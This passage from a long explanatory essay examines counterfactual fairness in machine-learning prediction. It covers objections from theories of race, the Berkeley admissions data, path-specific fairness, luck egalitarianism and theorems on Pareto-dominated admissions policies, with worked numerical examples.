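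However, the definition needs a boundary between race and the background variables, which keep their values when race changes. In an earlier example, Fair Add was unfair because 3 of the 7 points it removed came from family wealth, which was not an effect of the applicant's race. But if family wealth is part of what race is, it changes along with her race, and removing all 7 points is fair. Two people could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether family wealth is part of race.

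The answer depends on one's theory of race. Mossé and colleagues distinguish "thin" theories, which define a person's race by appearance and ancestry alone, from "thick" ones, which add social facts. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, includes social position, such as employment and housing conditions. On a thin theory, poor schooling and low family wealth are not part of race, so the constitutive objection mostly disappears. The objection stands on a thick theory, but Fair Add's removal of the whole average gap becomes easier to defend.

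### A bundle of sticks

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that researchers treat race as a "bundle of sticks", such as a person's name, neighbourhood or schooling. An experimenter can change one stick at a time, which Mossé and colleagues describe as testing whether any constituent of race causes worse treatment. This is close to Kusner and colleagues' idea of a shorthand for many interventions, but it requires researchers to list the components.

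One could combine it with counterfactual fairness by making every stick a protected attribute. This would change the predictions in the schooling example. Suppose a white man from an underfunded school scores 34 and a black man from a well-funded school scores 35. Fair Add compares them with their racial averages, 38 and 31, and gives them error terms of −4 and 4. If schooling is protected too, it compares them with the averages for white men from underfunded schools, 34, and black men from well-funded schools, 35, so both error terms are zero. The white applicant now gets credit for having attended an underfunded school, while the black applicant no longer gets credit for a disadvantage in schooling that he didn't have.

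Kohler-Hausmann objected that changing one of the elements that make up race can alter the others. For example, if researchers flooded a city with CVs from applicants called Jamal, employers might revise their estimate of how common the name is among black people, and the name would then signal something different. Mossé and colleagues reply that this effect is safe to ignore in a small experiment but not in a large policy change. By the same reasoning, it matters little to a question about a single applicant.

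Rubin and James Greiner suggested studying the perception of race instead of race itself. Mossé and colleagues think the same problem remains, because an employer's perception of an applicant's race is closely tied to their perception of the applicant's name and education.

### Which other world?

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask what "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" could mean. They think the answer depends on what race is, and they consider three views of what it is.

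- Biological theories hold that races are natural groups with inherited traits. Kasirzadeh and Smart regard these theories as scientifically discredited.
- Sceptics hold that races don't exist. There is then nothing to vary.
- Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and that the concept is worth keeping in order to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense can't be varied apart from that purpose.

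They conclude that counterfactual fairness may have to rely on the discredited biological view of race. They also reject Kusner and colleagues' appeal to experiments on the perception of race, arguing that there is no agreed perception of race either.

The weak step is the one about constructivists. Kasirzadeh and Smart assert it without much argument, and counterfactual fairness is meant to correct injustice, so it seems to fall within the permitted purpose. Even a sceptic about race can ask what would have happened if other people had classified Nora differently.

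Kasirzadeh and Smart's other argument is about similarity. In the philosopher David Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its supposition is true. But similarity is vague, and the obvious reading can give strange results. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world where the button failed would be far more like ours than one that had a nuclear war. Lewis offered priorities for ranking worlds, such as avoiding widespread violations of the laws of nature, but Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that nobody has worked out how to apply them to social categories.

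A structural causal model settles this question by rule, since it keeps the person's background variables and every equation except A's. The definition also doesn't require us to choose what Nora would have been instead of Latina, because it covers every value that A can take. But this only moves the vagueness into the choice of model, as Kasirzadeh and Smart recognise when they ask how anyone knows what does not causally depend on race. The same boundary problem arose with family wealth.

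Part of their criticism rests on a misreading, because they write that the definition supposes a change of race while everything else about the person stays the same. The equation they print also differs from Definition 5. Its right-hand side uses A = a′ instead of A = a as the evidence about the person, which turns it into the equal-score comparison discussed earlier. A predictor that ignores race would pass that comparison. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) similarly argue in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* that Kasirzadeh and Smart, like Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, overlook how a properly specified causal model changes a person's other attributes along with her race.

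Kasirzadeh and Smart usefully ask designers which theory of race they have adopted and why, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. The 2017 law-school study answers few of these questions. It takes its racial categories from the eight labels in the survey file.

### Race as a coarser description

Mossé and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed but try to keep causal models. They think the constitutive objection depends on putting race and its parts in the same model, so they put race in one model and its parts in another.

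They introduce the method with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. One model describes objects by shade, such as crimson, scarlet or turquoise, and the other only by colour, such as red or blue. An alignment is a function that translates the detailed model into the coarse one, here by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and turquoise to blue. An alignment is causally consistent if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the coarse model. Changing an object from crimson to turquoise stops the bird from pecking, and so does changing it from red to blue, so this alignment is causally consistent. The coarse model is then called a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

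Changing an object's colour from red to blue always changes its shade too, so a single model that contained both colour and shade wouldn't be modular. They can be in separate models, because each model only has to be modular within itself. Similarly, race can be a coarse description of a person's appearance, ancestry, schooling and so on. Changing a person's race then means changing some of those details so that the coarse description changes.

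Whether this works for the law-school data depends on causal consistency. In the schooling example, there are four ways to change a man's race from black to white.

| Change | LSAT before | LSAT after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, underfunded school → white, well-funded school | 30 | 39 | +9 |
| Black, underfunded school → white, underfunded school | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Black, well-funded school → white, well-funded school | 35 | 39 | +4 |
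| Black, well-funded school → white, underfunded school | 35 | 34 | −1 |

If race affected LSAT scores the way red affects the bird, the four differences would be equal. They range from −1 to 9, so the 7-point figure Fair Add uses for everybody isn't the effect of any of these changes. Mossé and colleagues allow the effects to be only approximately consistent, but then somebody has to decide how to combine them into one, which they acknowledge is partly a moral decision. They leave open whether any plausible alignment is consistent enough across settings.

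Their solution also doesn't fully meet the objection, because an alignment describes individuals and the objection is about the category of race. In the table, schooling never determines anyone's race, so it isn't part of race in a strong sense. If schooling did determine race in an alignment, that would imply that some people could change race by changing schools. Mossé and colleagues reply that race depends on so many attributes that a single change will rarely be enough. But this reply is still about individuals, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann had already accepted that individuals can depart from the category.

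Mossé and colleagues come closer to that claim when they distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Attribute discrimination means a person would have been treated better if her race had been different. Norm discrimination means she would have been treated better if race itself had been constituted differently, for example if being black in the United States had not involved poorer schooling. Norm discrimination concerns a different society, and one can model it by changing the alignment. Definition 5 covers only attribute discrimination. Someone who thinks norm discrimination is what matters has a reason to want another definition, but that doesn't prove Definition 5 is incoherent.

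### Comparing her neighbours with his

Alvarez and Ruggieri adopt the principle of "fairness given the difference", which they credit to Kohler-Hausmann. Under this principle, if sex affects salary, a test for sex discrimination shouldn't compare a woman with men who earn the same.

An older method, situation testing, makes that comparison. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. Situation testing finds the women and men in the bank's records whose salaries and account balances are closest to hers, then compares how often the bank refused each group. Counterfactual situation testing uses the same group of women but chooses the men differently. It uses a causal model to calculate what the woman's finances would have been had she been a man, then finds the men whose finances are closest to those. In the paper's example, the model calculates that a woman with a salary of 35,000 would have had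 a salary of 50,796 as a man.

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested this on 5,000 artificial loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, with a built-in disadvantage for women in salary and savings. With groups of 15, situation testing flagged 55 women and the new method flagged 288, so the number flagged depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The test isn't evidence about real banks, and the new method used the same equations that had generated the data.

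Alvarez and Ruggieri also present their method as an extension of counterfactual fairness that adds a measure of statistical confidence. A simple check of counterfactual fairness flagged 376 women whom the bank refused but whose counterfactuals it would have accepted. Their method flagged the same 376 and another 44 when the groups it compared included the woman and her counterfactual. They argue that a decision can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate. For example, the bank might refuse both a woman and her male counterfactual but accept most of the men who closely resemble him.

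In each of the five extra cases they list, the bank accepted every man in the comparison group, including the woman's counterfactual. The simple check would have flagged any of these women the bank had refused, so the bank must have given all five their loans. One counts as a potential case of discrimination only because the bank refused 1 of the 15 women most like her, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The method measures how the bank treats people similar to the applicant, which may be useful to a court looking for a pattern, but it no longer tests how the bank treated her.

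Counterfactual situation testing doesn't settle whether a lower salary is an effect of sex or part of what sex is. The method assumes it is an effect, since its graph has a causal arrow from sex to salary. The statistical confidence concerns only the difference between the two groups of neighbours, and it would be just as high if the causal model were wrong.

### Leaving race as it is

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), Lucius Bynum, Joshua Loftus and Julia Stoyanovich proposed replacing the intervention on race with backtracking counterfactuals. Loftus had also co-written the 2017 paper. An ordinary counterfactual keeps the background variables and replaces an equation, whereas a backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background variables to values that would have led to a different result.

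In the model X = A + U, the applicant with A = 0 who scored 2 would have scored 3 with A = 1. The backtracking question of what would have been different if she had scored 3 with A still 0 does not require imagining her in another group. The answer is that her U would have been 3 instead of 2.

Questions of this kind can still reveal unequal treatment. In the invented law-school example, black women score 30 on average and white women 37. If a school requires a score of 36, a black woman needs an error term of at least 6 to get in, while a white woman needs only −1. The black woman who scored 34 has an error term of 4, so the school rejects her, although it accepts white women with lower error terms.

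This avoids the objection about manipulation and most of the puzzle about what she would be like as a white woman, but it still requires a causal model. The 7-point difference between the two thresholds comes from the same equation that Fair Add uses, and it indicates unfairness only if an error term of 4 represents the same ability or effort in both groups. If family wealth is part of the error term, a black woman and a white woman with the same error term may have had very different chances to prepare for the test.

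## Does the definition forbid too much, or too little?

Even with a correct causal model, Definition 5 could be the wrong test of fairness, because some fair predictions could fail it or some unfair ones could pass. Beigang (2020) argues in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* that it is too strict.

### A driver with poor sight

In Beigang's example, a transport department tests people's driving ability, predicts their accident rates from the results and uses the predictions to decide who gets a licence. A severe visual impairment is a disability, and therefore a protected attribute, and it makes people drive worse. If it lowers one applicant's score by 40 points out of 100, Definition 5 requires the department to predict the same accident rate for her as it would if she could see well, so the department can't count those points against her. Beigang thinks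 it is fair to count them, and concludes that a prediction can be fair without being counterfactually fair.

A defender could answer that Kusner and colleagues let the user choose the protected attributes, and that visual impairment shouldn't be one of them when the question is who may drive. But leaving it out would also remove any protection against predictions that exaggerate the risk it poses.

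Beigang's own proposal keeps that protection. It starts from Benjamin Eidelson's account of discrimination, in which treating people differently because of a trait is wrong only if it fails to respect someone's standing as a person. Ignoring evidence about the individual is one way to fail. A landlord does this if he turns away a tenant because of her religion, despite her secure job and good references. Beigang concludes that a protected attribute may influence a prediction, but no more than it influences the outcome itself. For a person with features x, the attribute's effect on the outcome is

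α(Y) = P(Y_{A←a}(U) | X = x, A = a) − P(Y_{A←a′}(U) | X = x, A = a),

and α(Ŷ) is the same quantity for the prediction. The new criterion, causal relevance fairness, requires

α(Ŷ) ≤ α(Y).

If poor sight raises the applicant's chance of an accident from 2% to 10%, it is allowed to raise her predicted chance by up to 8 percentage points. Raising the prediction from 2% to 10% would therefore pass, but raising it to 25% would fail.

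The inequality works only when Y is something bad, such as an accident. If race lowers a student's chance of good grades by 10 percentage points, α(Y) is −10. A predictor that removes the effect of race violates the inequality, because 0 is greater than −10, while one that doubles the effect satisfies it. Predicting bad grades instead of good ones fixes this problem.

The criterion's reliance on the recorded outcome is harder to fix. In the earlier policing example, segregated housing and heavier policing raise both recorded arrests and the regression's predictions by 2 for one racial group, so Beigang's criterion accepts a predictor that Definition 5 rejects. Beigang anticipates this objection and replies that in most striking cases of discrimination the attribute has no effect on the outcome, citing research in which racial gaps in crime rates vanish once researchers control for socioeconomic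 factors. But if race affects people's socioeconomic position, it still affects crime through that position, and α(Y) includes this effect. The criterion suits outcomes such as car accidents, where the attribute's effect isn't itself an injustice.

### Passing the test and still being unfair

A definition of fairness should also be sufficient, meaning that every prediction that satisfies it is fair. Beigang explains what a counterexample would have to look like but doesn't give one. The conference poster *Fairness and Machine Fairness* describes a case that can be used to build one. A law school finds that race affects how studious its applicants are, so it looks for another basis for admission. The applicants come from two high schools, both perfectly integrated. If race had no effect on which school a student attended, Lemma 1 would allow the law school to admit everyone from one high school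 and nobody from the other. That would be unfair to half the applicants, though not because of their race.

Silva would not be troubled by this, since he has pointed out that a coin flip also satisfies the definition. He thinks anyone who expects counterfactual fairness to settle every other requirement has "seriously misunderstood it". That defence is reasonable, but it means the definition covers less than its name suggests, because it rules out only unfairness due to the protected attribute.

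### The women who applied to Berkeley

In autumn 1973, 12,763 people applied to graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. In 1975, Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined each department separately and found no significant pattern of bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

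For example, suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 20 to the second, 48 + 4 = 52 men get in. If 20 of 100 women apply to the first and 80 to the second, 12 + 16 = 28 women get in.

Admissions in this example fail Definition 5 if sex influences which department people choose. A woman who applied to the harder department might have applied to the easier one had she been a man, and her chance of admission would then have been 60% instead of 20%. Kusner and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their supplement that the difference is acceptable if applicants control their choice of course, because free will "overrides" whatever cultural conditions lie behind that choice.

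Their Definition 7 therefore lets the user sort the causal routes from A into fair and unfair ones. Write X_F for the features that lie on no unfair route. A predictor is path-dependent counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a, X_F←x_F}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′, X_F←x_F}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y and every a′. The new part of the subscript holds the features in X_F at their real values while A changes. At Berkeley, this means asking whether a woman who applied to the harder department would have had the same chance there as a man. If the user declares every feature fair, Definition 7 becomes the Carson question about an otherwise identical applicant, and if none is fair, it becomes Definition 5.

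#### Sorting arrows instead of features

A feature can lie on a fair route and an unfair one at once. Chiappa and Gillam handle this by changing A only along the unfair routes. Suppose that A is 1 for women, M is an applicant's preparation in mathematics, and L measures how easy her chosen department is to enter, with

M = −A + e_M

L = M − 2A + e_L

and a predictor Ŷ = M + L. Women lose one point of preparation because teachers steered them away from mathematics, which the university considers unfair. Weaker preparation also leads people to departments that are harder to enter. Apart from that, women prefer departments that are 2 points harder to enter, which the university considers fair.

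A woman with M = 3 and L = 2 has e_M = 4 and e_L = 1. Three treatments of the routes give her different predictions.

| Treatment | M | L | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Chiappa and Gillam: correct the unfair routes only | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Correct every route, as Definition 5 requires | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Chiappa and Gillam restore the point of preparation and its effect on her choice of department, but leave her preference as it was. Definition 7 can't do this because L lies on an unfair route, so it isn't in X_F and changes completely when A changes. A predictor that gave her 7 would fail the definition, because she would have received 9 as a man. When fair and unfair routes share a feature, Definition 7 forbids more than its user intended.

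Chiappa and Gillam also tried their method on a smaller Berkeley dataset of 4,526 applicants, to which they had added an artificial bias against women. A predictor that used both sex and department was right 71.6% of the time, and one that used only department was right 67.9% of the time. Their method removed the added bias and was right 67.1% of the time, only slightly less often than the department-only predictor. The experiment assumes that it is fair for sex to affect admission through choice of department.

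### Who decides which routes are fair?

The mathematics does not determine which effects of sex are unfair, so Chiappa and Gillam had to decide. They simply state that the effect through department choice "is not unfair". On income records, they removed the effect through marital status but kept the effects through education and occupation. On loan records, they removed the effect through savings and housing but kept the effect through the size and length of the loan.

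*Causal Fairness Analysis* makes the user's role explicit. Its auditing procedure takes as input a "business necessity set", a list of variables whose influence the user regards as legitimate. In one example, male employees of the US government earn $14,000 a year more than female employees. The procedure attributes $9,980 to a direct effect of sex and $5,126 to an effect through marital status, education and work. The analyst includes age, race and nationality in the set but not those three variables, so the $5,126 counts as evidence of discrimination. It would have counted as legitimate if she had included them.

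The Berkeley case shows how much can depend on that decision. Bickel and his colleagues did not think their result made the outcome fair. They wrote that women "are shunted by their socialisation and education" toward fields that are more crowded, less well funded and worse for finding a job. Loftus and colleagues, the same four researchers who had appealed to free will a year earlier, quote this passage and largely agree with it. They write that applicants had some say over where they applied, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the shortage of female role models in some professions. Later in the review, they call the fairness of the department route a "judgement call", though one that many analysts would accept.

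Even this leaves open who should decide whether the department route is fair. An admissions office has an interest in calling it fair, because then the office has nothing to correct. If the university as a whole decides, it could respond by funding more places in the crowded departments, which a predictor cannot do.

### What can the Berkeley data prove?

Suppose everyone agrees that sex can fairly affect admission through the choice of department. The university then satisfies Definition 7 only if sex has no direct effect on admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* shows that, if nothing hidden affects both department choice and admission, one can test this by comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department, as Bickel did. A test that averages over departments is weaker, because one department's bias against women can cancel another's bias against men.

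The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor, such as the state an applicant lives in, could well affect both. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to one department whose committee prefers Californians.

| Applicants | Californians | Others | Total admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 15 of 25 (60%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 30 of 100 |
| Women | 30 of 75 (40%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | 30 of 100 |

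The department admits 30% of each sex, but a woman's chance is 20 points lower than that of a man from the same place.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* gives a test that allows for such hidden causes. For each department, the test adds two numbers. The first is the share of all men who applied there and were admitted, or the same share of all women, whichever is larger. The second is the corresponding figure for those who applied there and were rejected. If the sum is more than 100%, sex must have a direct effect on admission. Without a direct effect, the department would either admit or reject each person whichever sex they were. The two numbers are the minimum shares of people in these two groups, and nobody belongs to both, so the sum could not exceed 100%. The argument assumes that sex shares no hidden cause with the choice of department or with admission.

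The authors applied the test to the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities compatible with the data, and none violated the limit. They conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these records, because passing the test shows only that the data can be explained without direct discrimination.

The test was also very unlikely to fail. The sum for a department can't exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did, so it can be over 100% only if those two shares together are. With applicants spread over six departments, that would not happen even if every committee were prejudiced.

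### Two effects that cancel

Plecko and Bareinboim have a more troubling example in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, about salaries at a start-up company. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, X an employee's performance, and Y the salary:

X = −A + U_x

Y = A + X + U_y.

Women perform one point better on average, and the company pays men one point more than women for the same performance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

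Y = A + (−A + U_x) + U_y = U_x + U_y,

so A drops out. A woman with U_x = 5 and U_y = 0 performs at 5 and earns 5. As a man she would have performed at 4 and still earned 5. Judged by Definition 5, her salary is fair, but a man who performed at 5, with the same U_y, would earn 6.

Silva replies that the definition constrains a predictor Ŷ yet to be built, while the example contains only an existing outcome, Y. He and his co-authors had little interest in diagnosing existing outcomes. If the company wanted a counterfactually fair predictor of salary, the best one would be Ŷ = U_x, which it can calculate as A + X. Silva sees nothing wrong with using A in that formula, since the fair formula for the red car also uses it. Anyone who would rather reward performance itself should declare the route from A to X fair, and then the predictor may use X but not A.

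The reply is right about the definition's purpose, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the company set salaries by Silva's predictor, A + X, it would still pay men one point more for the same performance, and the predictor would pass Definition 5. His suggestion to declare the route fair removes the bias, but it replaces Definition 5 with a path-specific version.

The same formula can also compensate for a disadvantage. Suppose A is 1 for applicants whose group had worse schools, and X is an applicant's test score. The first equation then means that the worse schools lowered their scores by a point, and A + X adds it back, as Fair Add does. Whether the formula discriminates or compensates depends on why the groups differ in X, and whether they deserve credit for the difference.

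### Paying for what one did not choose

Kusner and colleagues object to using an outcome that reflects how the world punishes people for things "out of their control". Loftus and colleagues generalise this into a principle that people shouldn't have different outcomes because of factors they can't control, such as perceived race or place of birth. They link it to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* also connects luck egalitarianism with counterfactual fairness.

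The principle is a plausible reason to reject the law-school predictors that use raw scores, but it doesn't match the definition very closely. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* describes an internship that requires fluent English and Spanish. Every student could have taken Spanish at school, but only some did. Many Hispanic students are fluent anyway because they speak it at home. The employer gives all applicants a Spanish exam.

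Ethnicity affects the exam result, so a counterfactually fair predictor has to remove its influence. A luck egalitarian would also consider the students' choices. A student who turned down the Spanish class could have avoided her disadvantage, although a Hispanic classmate who made the same choice isn't disadvantaged by it. Definition 5 treats her lack of Spanish as an effect of her ethnicity, even if she could easily have learned the language. The intern also has to speak Spanish, regardless of why an applicant can't.

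Eyal (2007), in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*, argues that disadvantages resulting from perfectly free choice can still be unjust. If he is right, the effect of sex on admission through department choice at Berkeley could be unfair even if no one had steered women toward particular departments. A woman who freely chose a crowded subject did nothing to deserve worse odds than a man who chose a subject with plenty of places. One might hold her responsible only for the odds she would have faced in a fair society, but that requires working out how many places each subject would have there.

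### Is "knowledge" a fair basis for admission?

Fair K ranks law-school applicants by K, the "knowledge" that remains once the model has separated out race and sex. If people shouldn't be disadvantaged by bad luck, separating out race and sex isn't enough to make K fair. K can still reflect anything else that raises an applicant's scores, including private tutoring, good health and natural talent, most of which applicants don't choose.

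Removing race alone can even increase the effects of luck. In the earlier schooling example, a black man from a well-funded school led a white man from an underfunded one by 1 point, and Fair Add widened that lead to 8 points.

Using K to reward effort might also mean rewarding luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* points out that how hard people try might be inseparable from how talented they are, and most people regard talent as a matter of luck.

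K is also a doubtful measure of knowledge. Suppose a black applicant and a white applicant have the same K, but the black applicant's LSAT score is 7 points lower. If the test is biased, they may know the same amount, and "knowledge" is a good name for K. If the black applicant's schools taught her less, she knows less, and K is closer to what she would have known at better schools. The model's equations are the same in both cases, so the model can't distinguish them. Similarly, it would be hard to tell from driving test scores whether the test was biased or a driver had impaired vision.

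Another study in the 2017 supplement shows that the name of such a variable is poor evidence of what it measures. Kusner and colleagues took records of 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, and modelled arrests, searches and the use of force as effects of race and a hidden factor called "Criminality". They assumed that this factor was independent of race and meant it to cover other things about a person that the police had acted on, which could include his clothes or the street he was standing on. They said that the model was only an illustration and had no solid theoretical basis, but by Lemma 1 a predictor based on "Criminality" would be counterfactually fair within it.

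Relational egalitarianism may suit the definition better. Its supporters, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as critics of luck egalitarianism, think that justice is about equal social relations, not cancelling luck. That would explain why the definition protects race and sex, which have long been used to treat people as inferior, but not talent or good health. On this view, applicants don't need to deserve their K. The law school has to show that ranking them by K doesn't pass on the disadvantages of race and sex, and it needs a reason other than desert to value K. The obvious reason would be that K predicts success, but Fair K predicted first-year grades less accurately than any of the study's other three predictors.

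## What would follow if a law school admitted students by it?

Fair K and Fair Add predict grades, but a law school also has to decide whom to admit, a difference Silva stresses. A school can predict each applicant's first-year average (FYA) separately, but every offer leaves one fewer place for everyone else. The 2017 definition leaves out this competition by design. Silva concedes that the paper's abstract used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably.

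If the causal model is right, a school that admits the applicants with the highest Fair Add predictions makes counterfactually fair decisions. Changing one applicant's race would change neither her prediction nor anyone else's, so the same people would get in. But a school could still use fair predictions unfairly, for example by requiring a prediction of 0.5 from black applicants and only 0.3 from white ones. Silva expects schools to add other considerations when they turn predictions into decisions, such as a minimum number of students from a particular background. He advises against training a predictor on past admissions decisions, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done.

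### When fairness requires a lottery

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, apply the definition directly to decisions. Let D be 1 for an offer and 0 for a rejection. A policy is counterfactually fair if

E[D_{A←a′} | X = x, A = a] = E[D | X = x, A = a],

so applicants with a given file must have the same chance of admission as they would have had in the other group.

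Suppose 200 people apply for 100 places. High scorers have an 80% chance of graduating, and low scorers have a 40% chance.

| Group | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 60 | 40 |
| Disadvantaged | 40 | 60 |

Suppose also that any applicant might have scored either high or low in the other group. Some applicants have the best chance of admission, say the high scorers in the advantaged group. In the disadvantaged group, some of them would have scored high and some low, so their chance would have been an average of the chances for high and low scorers there. Counterfactual fairness requires this average to equal their actual chance. Since no applicant has a better chance, the two can be equal only if everyone in the disadvantaged group has that same chance. By the same reasoning, the low scorers in the advantaged group must have it too, so every applicant has a chance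 of 1/2, whatever her score.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general version, their Theorem 2, for any finite set of possible files. Let Z be the part of a file that the protected attribute doesn't affect. If an applicant could have had any file with the same Z had they belonged to the other group, a fair policy can depend only on Z. For example, a school that also recorded age could admit people by age, but not by test score.

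The theorem covers policies that use only an applicant's file. A policy based on knowledge itself would be fair, but nobody can observe knowledge, and FairLearning's estimates of it can depend on the applicant's group.

### Pareto dominance

In the example, the lottery admits 50 people from each group, and 60 of the 100 graduate. The school could instead admit 48 high scorers from the advantaged group and 52 people from the disadvantaged group, including all 40 of its high scorers and 12 low scorers. About 75 would then graduate. Anyone who wants more graduates, more students from the disadvantaged group, or both would prefer this policy.

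Economists call a policy Pareto dominated if some feasible alternative is at least as good by everyone's preferences and better by somebody's. It is strongly dominated if the alternative is better by everyone's. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider people who value an applicant's admission at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · (1 if she belongs to the target group, otherwise 0),

where λ is zero or more and differs from person to person. More generally, their Theorem 1 requires that people agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to order applicants within each group. It also requires that u have a density, which means that no sizeable set of applicants has exactly the same value.

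The proof compares the number of choices a school has with the number of conditions it must meet. Any policy that is not strongly dominated has one cutoff for each group, so a school with two groups has two cutoffs to choose. The limit on places fixes one of them. A fairness definition that imposes several further conditions can then be met only by coincidence, which the theorem rules out for "almost every" distribution of applicants. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a target.

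The results differ between causal definitions of fairness.

| Definition | Requirement for admissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and among those who wouldn't | Strongly dominated for almost every distribution |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal rates among people in the same broad category who would have the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected | Strongly dominated for almost every distribution |
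| Path-specific fairness, averaged within broad categories | Equal chances on average if race changed only along the forbidden routes | Strongly dominated for almost every distribution |
| Counterfactual fairness, and path-specific fairness for each complete file | Equal chances for people with each file | Depends only on Z, under the conditions of Theorem 2 |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, an equal share of each group would have graduated if admitted | Strongly dominated in some common cases where the target group has lower graduation rates |

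Nilforoshan and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as covering counterfactual fairness, but the theorem's conditions exclude the usual form of the definition. For path-specific definitions, the theorem requires at least two categories that each contain members of every group. Counterfactual fairness compares people by their complete files, which record their group, so each category contains members of only one group. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which later incorporated these results, and rely on the lottery theorem instead. They also say that the general result doesn't cover demographic parity, which adds only one condition, so an undominated policy can sometimes satisfy it.

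#### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the results with 100,000 imaginary applicants for 50,000 places. A third of the applicants belong to a target group with poorer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect how well prepared people are, and both affect their test scores. The published equations imply an average score of 51 for the target group and 60 for the other. The college sees only race and score. It sets λ at 1/4, so it would prefer a target-group applicant to one from the other group whose chance of graduating is less than 25 percentage points higher.

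Under counterfactual fairness, the college must still admit every applicant with probability 1/2, which gives the target group about 16,700 places. The same is true under a path-specific version that forbids only the influence of race that runs through opportunities to the test score. For every causal definition in the simulation, some other policy would produce both more graduates and more students from the target group.

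Nilforoshan and colleagues warn that such definitions could harm the groups they are meant to protect. Whether they do depends on the policy used for comparison. In the 200-person example, admission by score alone would take 60 people from the advantaged group and 40 from the disadvantaged group, and 80 would graduate. Under the lottery, 20 fewer people would graduate, but the disadvantaged group would get 10 more places. The lottery harms that group only when compared with a policy that sets a separate cutoff for each group.

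#### Does the critique apply to Fair Add?

The lottery theorem does not hold if race changes everyone's score by the same amount. Each applicant then has only one possible score in the other group, so the argument about averages fails. In the invented example where race lowers LSAT scores by 7 points, a school could fairly require 37 from white applicants and 30 from black applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, but the law-school study's Fair Add model assumes them.

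Fair Add also avoids Pareto dominance if its equations are right. It ranks applicants of the same race and sex in the same order as the Full predictor, so a single cutoff on Fair Add's predictions is equivalent to a separate cutoff for each group on Full's. Someone who wanted high first-year grades and gave each group a bonus equal to the disadvantage Full predicts for it would choose the same policy. This argument doesn't apply to Fair K, which can rank people within a group differently from Full. When it does, a school that valued predicted grades could do better with group cutoffs on Full's predictions.

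Someone can also reject the preferences in the theorem. A person who thinks no applicant should lose a place because of her race may accept fewer graduates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow that people might favour a fair process on principle, or because it builds trust, but complain that the mathematical definitions often come without a clear ethical justification. The theorems make explicit what a school gives up by following such a principle, but they can't show that it gives up too much.

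### Should a school treat an unjust outcome as fate?

Silva considers a different objection better motivated. A disadvantage that lowered an applicant's test score may also make law school harder for her. Suppose that Fair Add predicts an FYA of 0.42 for a black woman, but race will lower her grades by another 0.3 once she enrols. Students like her would then earn 0.12 on average. If her risk of failure is higher than the fair prediction suggests, admitting her might not help her, and a less demanding school might serve her better.

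The 2017 supplement discussed a similar case, in which a bank lends fairly but customers keep avoiding women-owned businesses. Kusner and colleagues accepted that a fair predictor can't change the customers' behaviour, and that the policy may seem unfair to the bank. They hoped that fair lending would still lead to more successful women-owned businesses, and that these would weaken the prejudice over time.

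Silva replies that a higher chance of failure doesn't mean an applicant is destined to fail. He objects to an admissions officer who rejects people from a disadvantaged group for their own protection, because this assumes that the applicant must bear the consequences of failing. Governments or charities could cover part of a borrower's risk, and a demanding university could help struggling students transfer quickly to a programme that suits them better. These measures would reduce what an applicant stands to lose, and they wouldn't require anyone to understate her risk of failing.

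He also suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases before ranking the rest by fair predictions. If race lowers the ordinary prediction, a black applicant who narrowly fails the screening might have passed had she been white. The screening is then unfair to her by Definition 5, even if the later ranking is fair. A school that screens this way puts protecting some applicants from likely failure above treating them as it would have if they belonged to another group.

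### Choosing a decision by its effects

*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the original paper, takes a more direct approach than hoping that fair predictions will change society. Its method selects people to receive a benefit by predicting how the benefit would change their lives.

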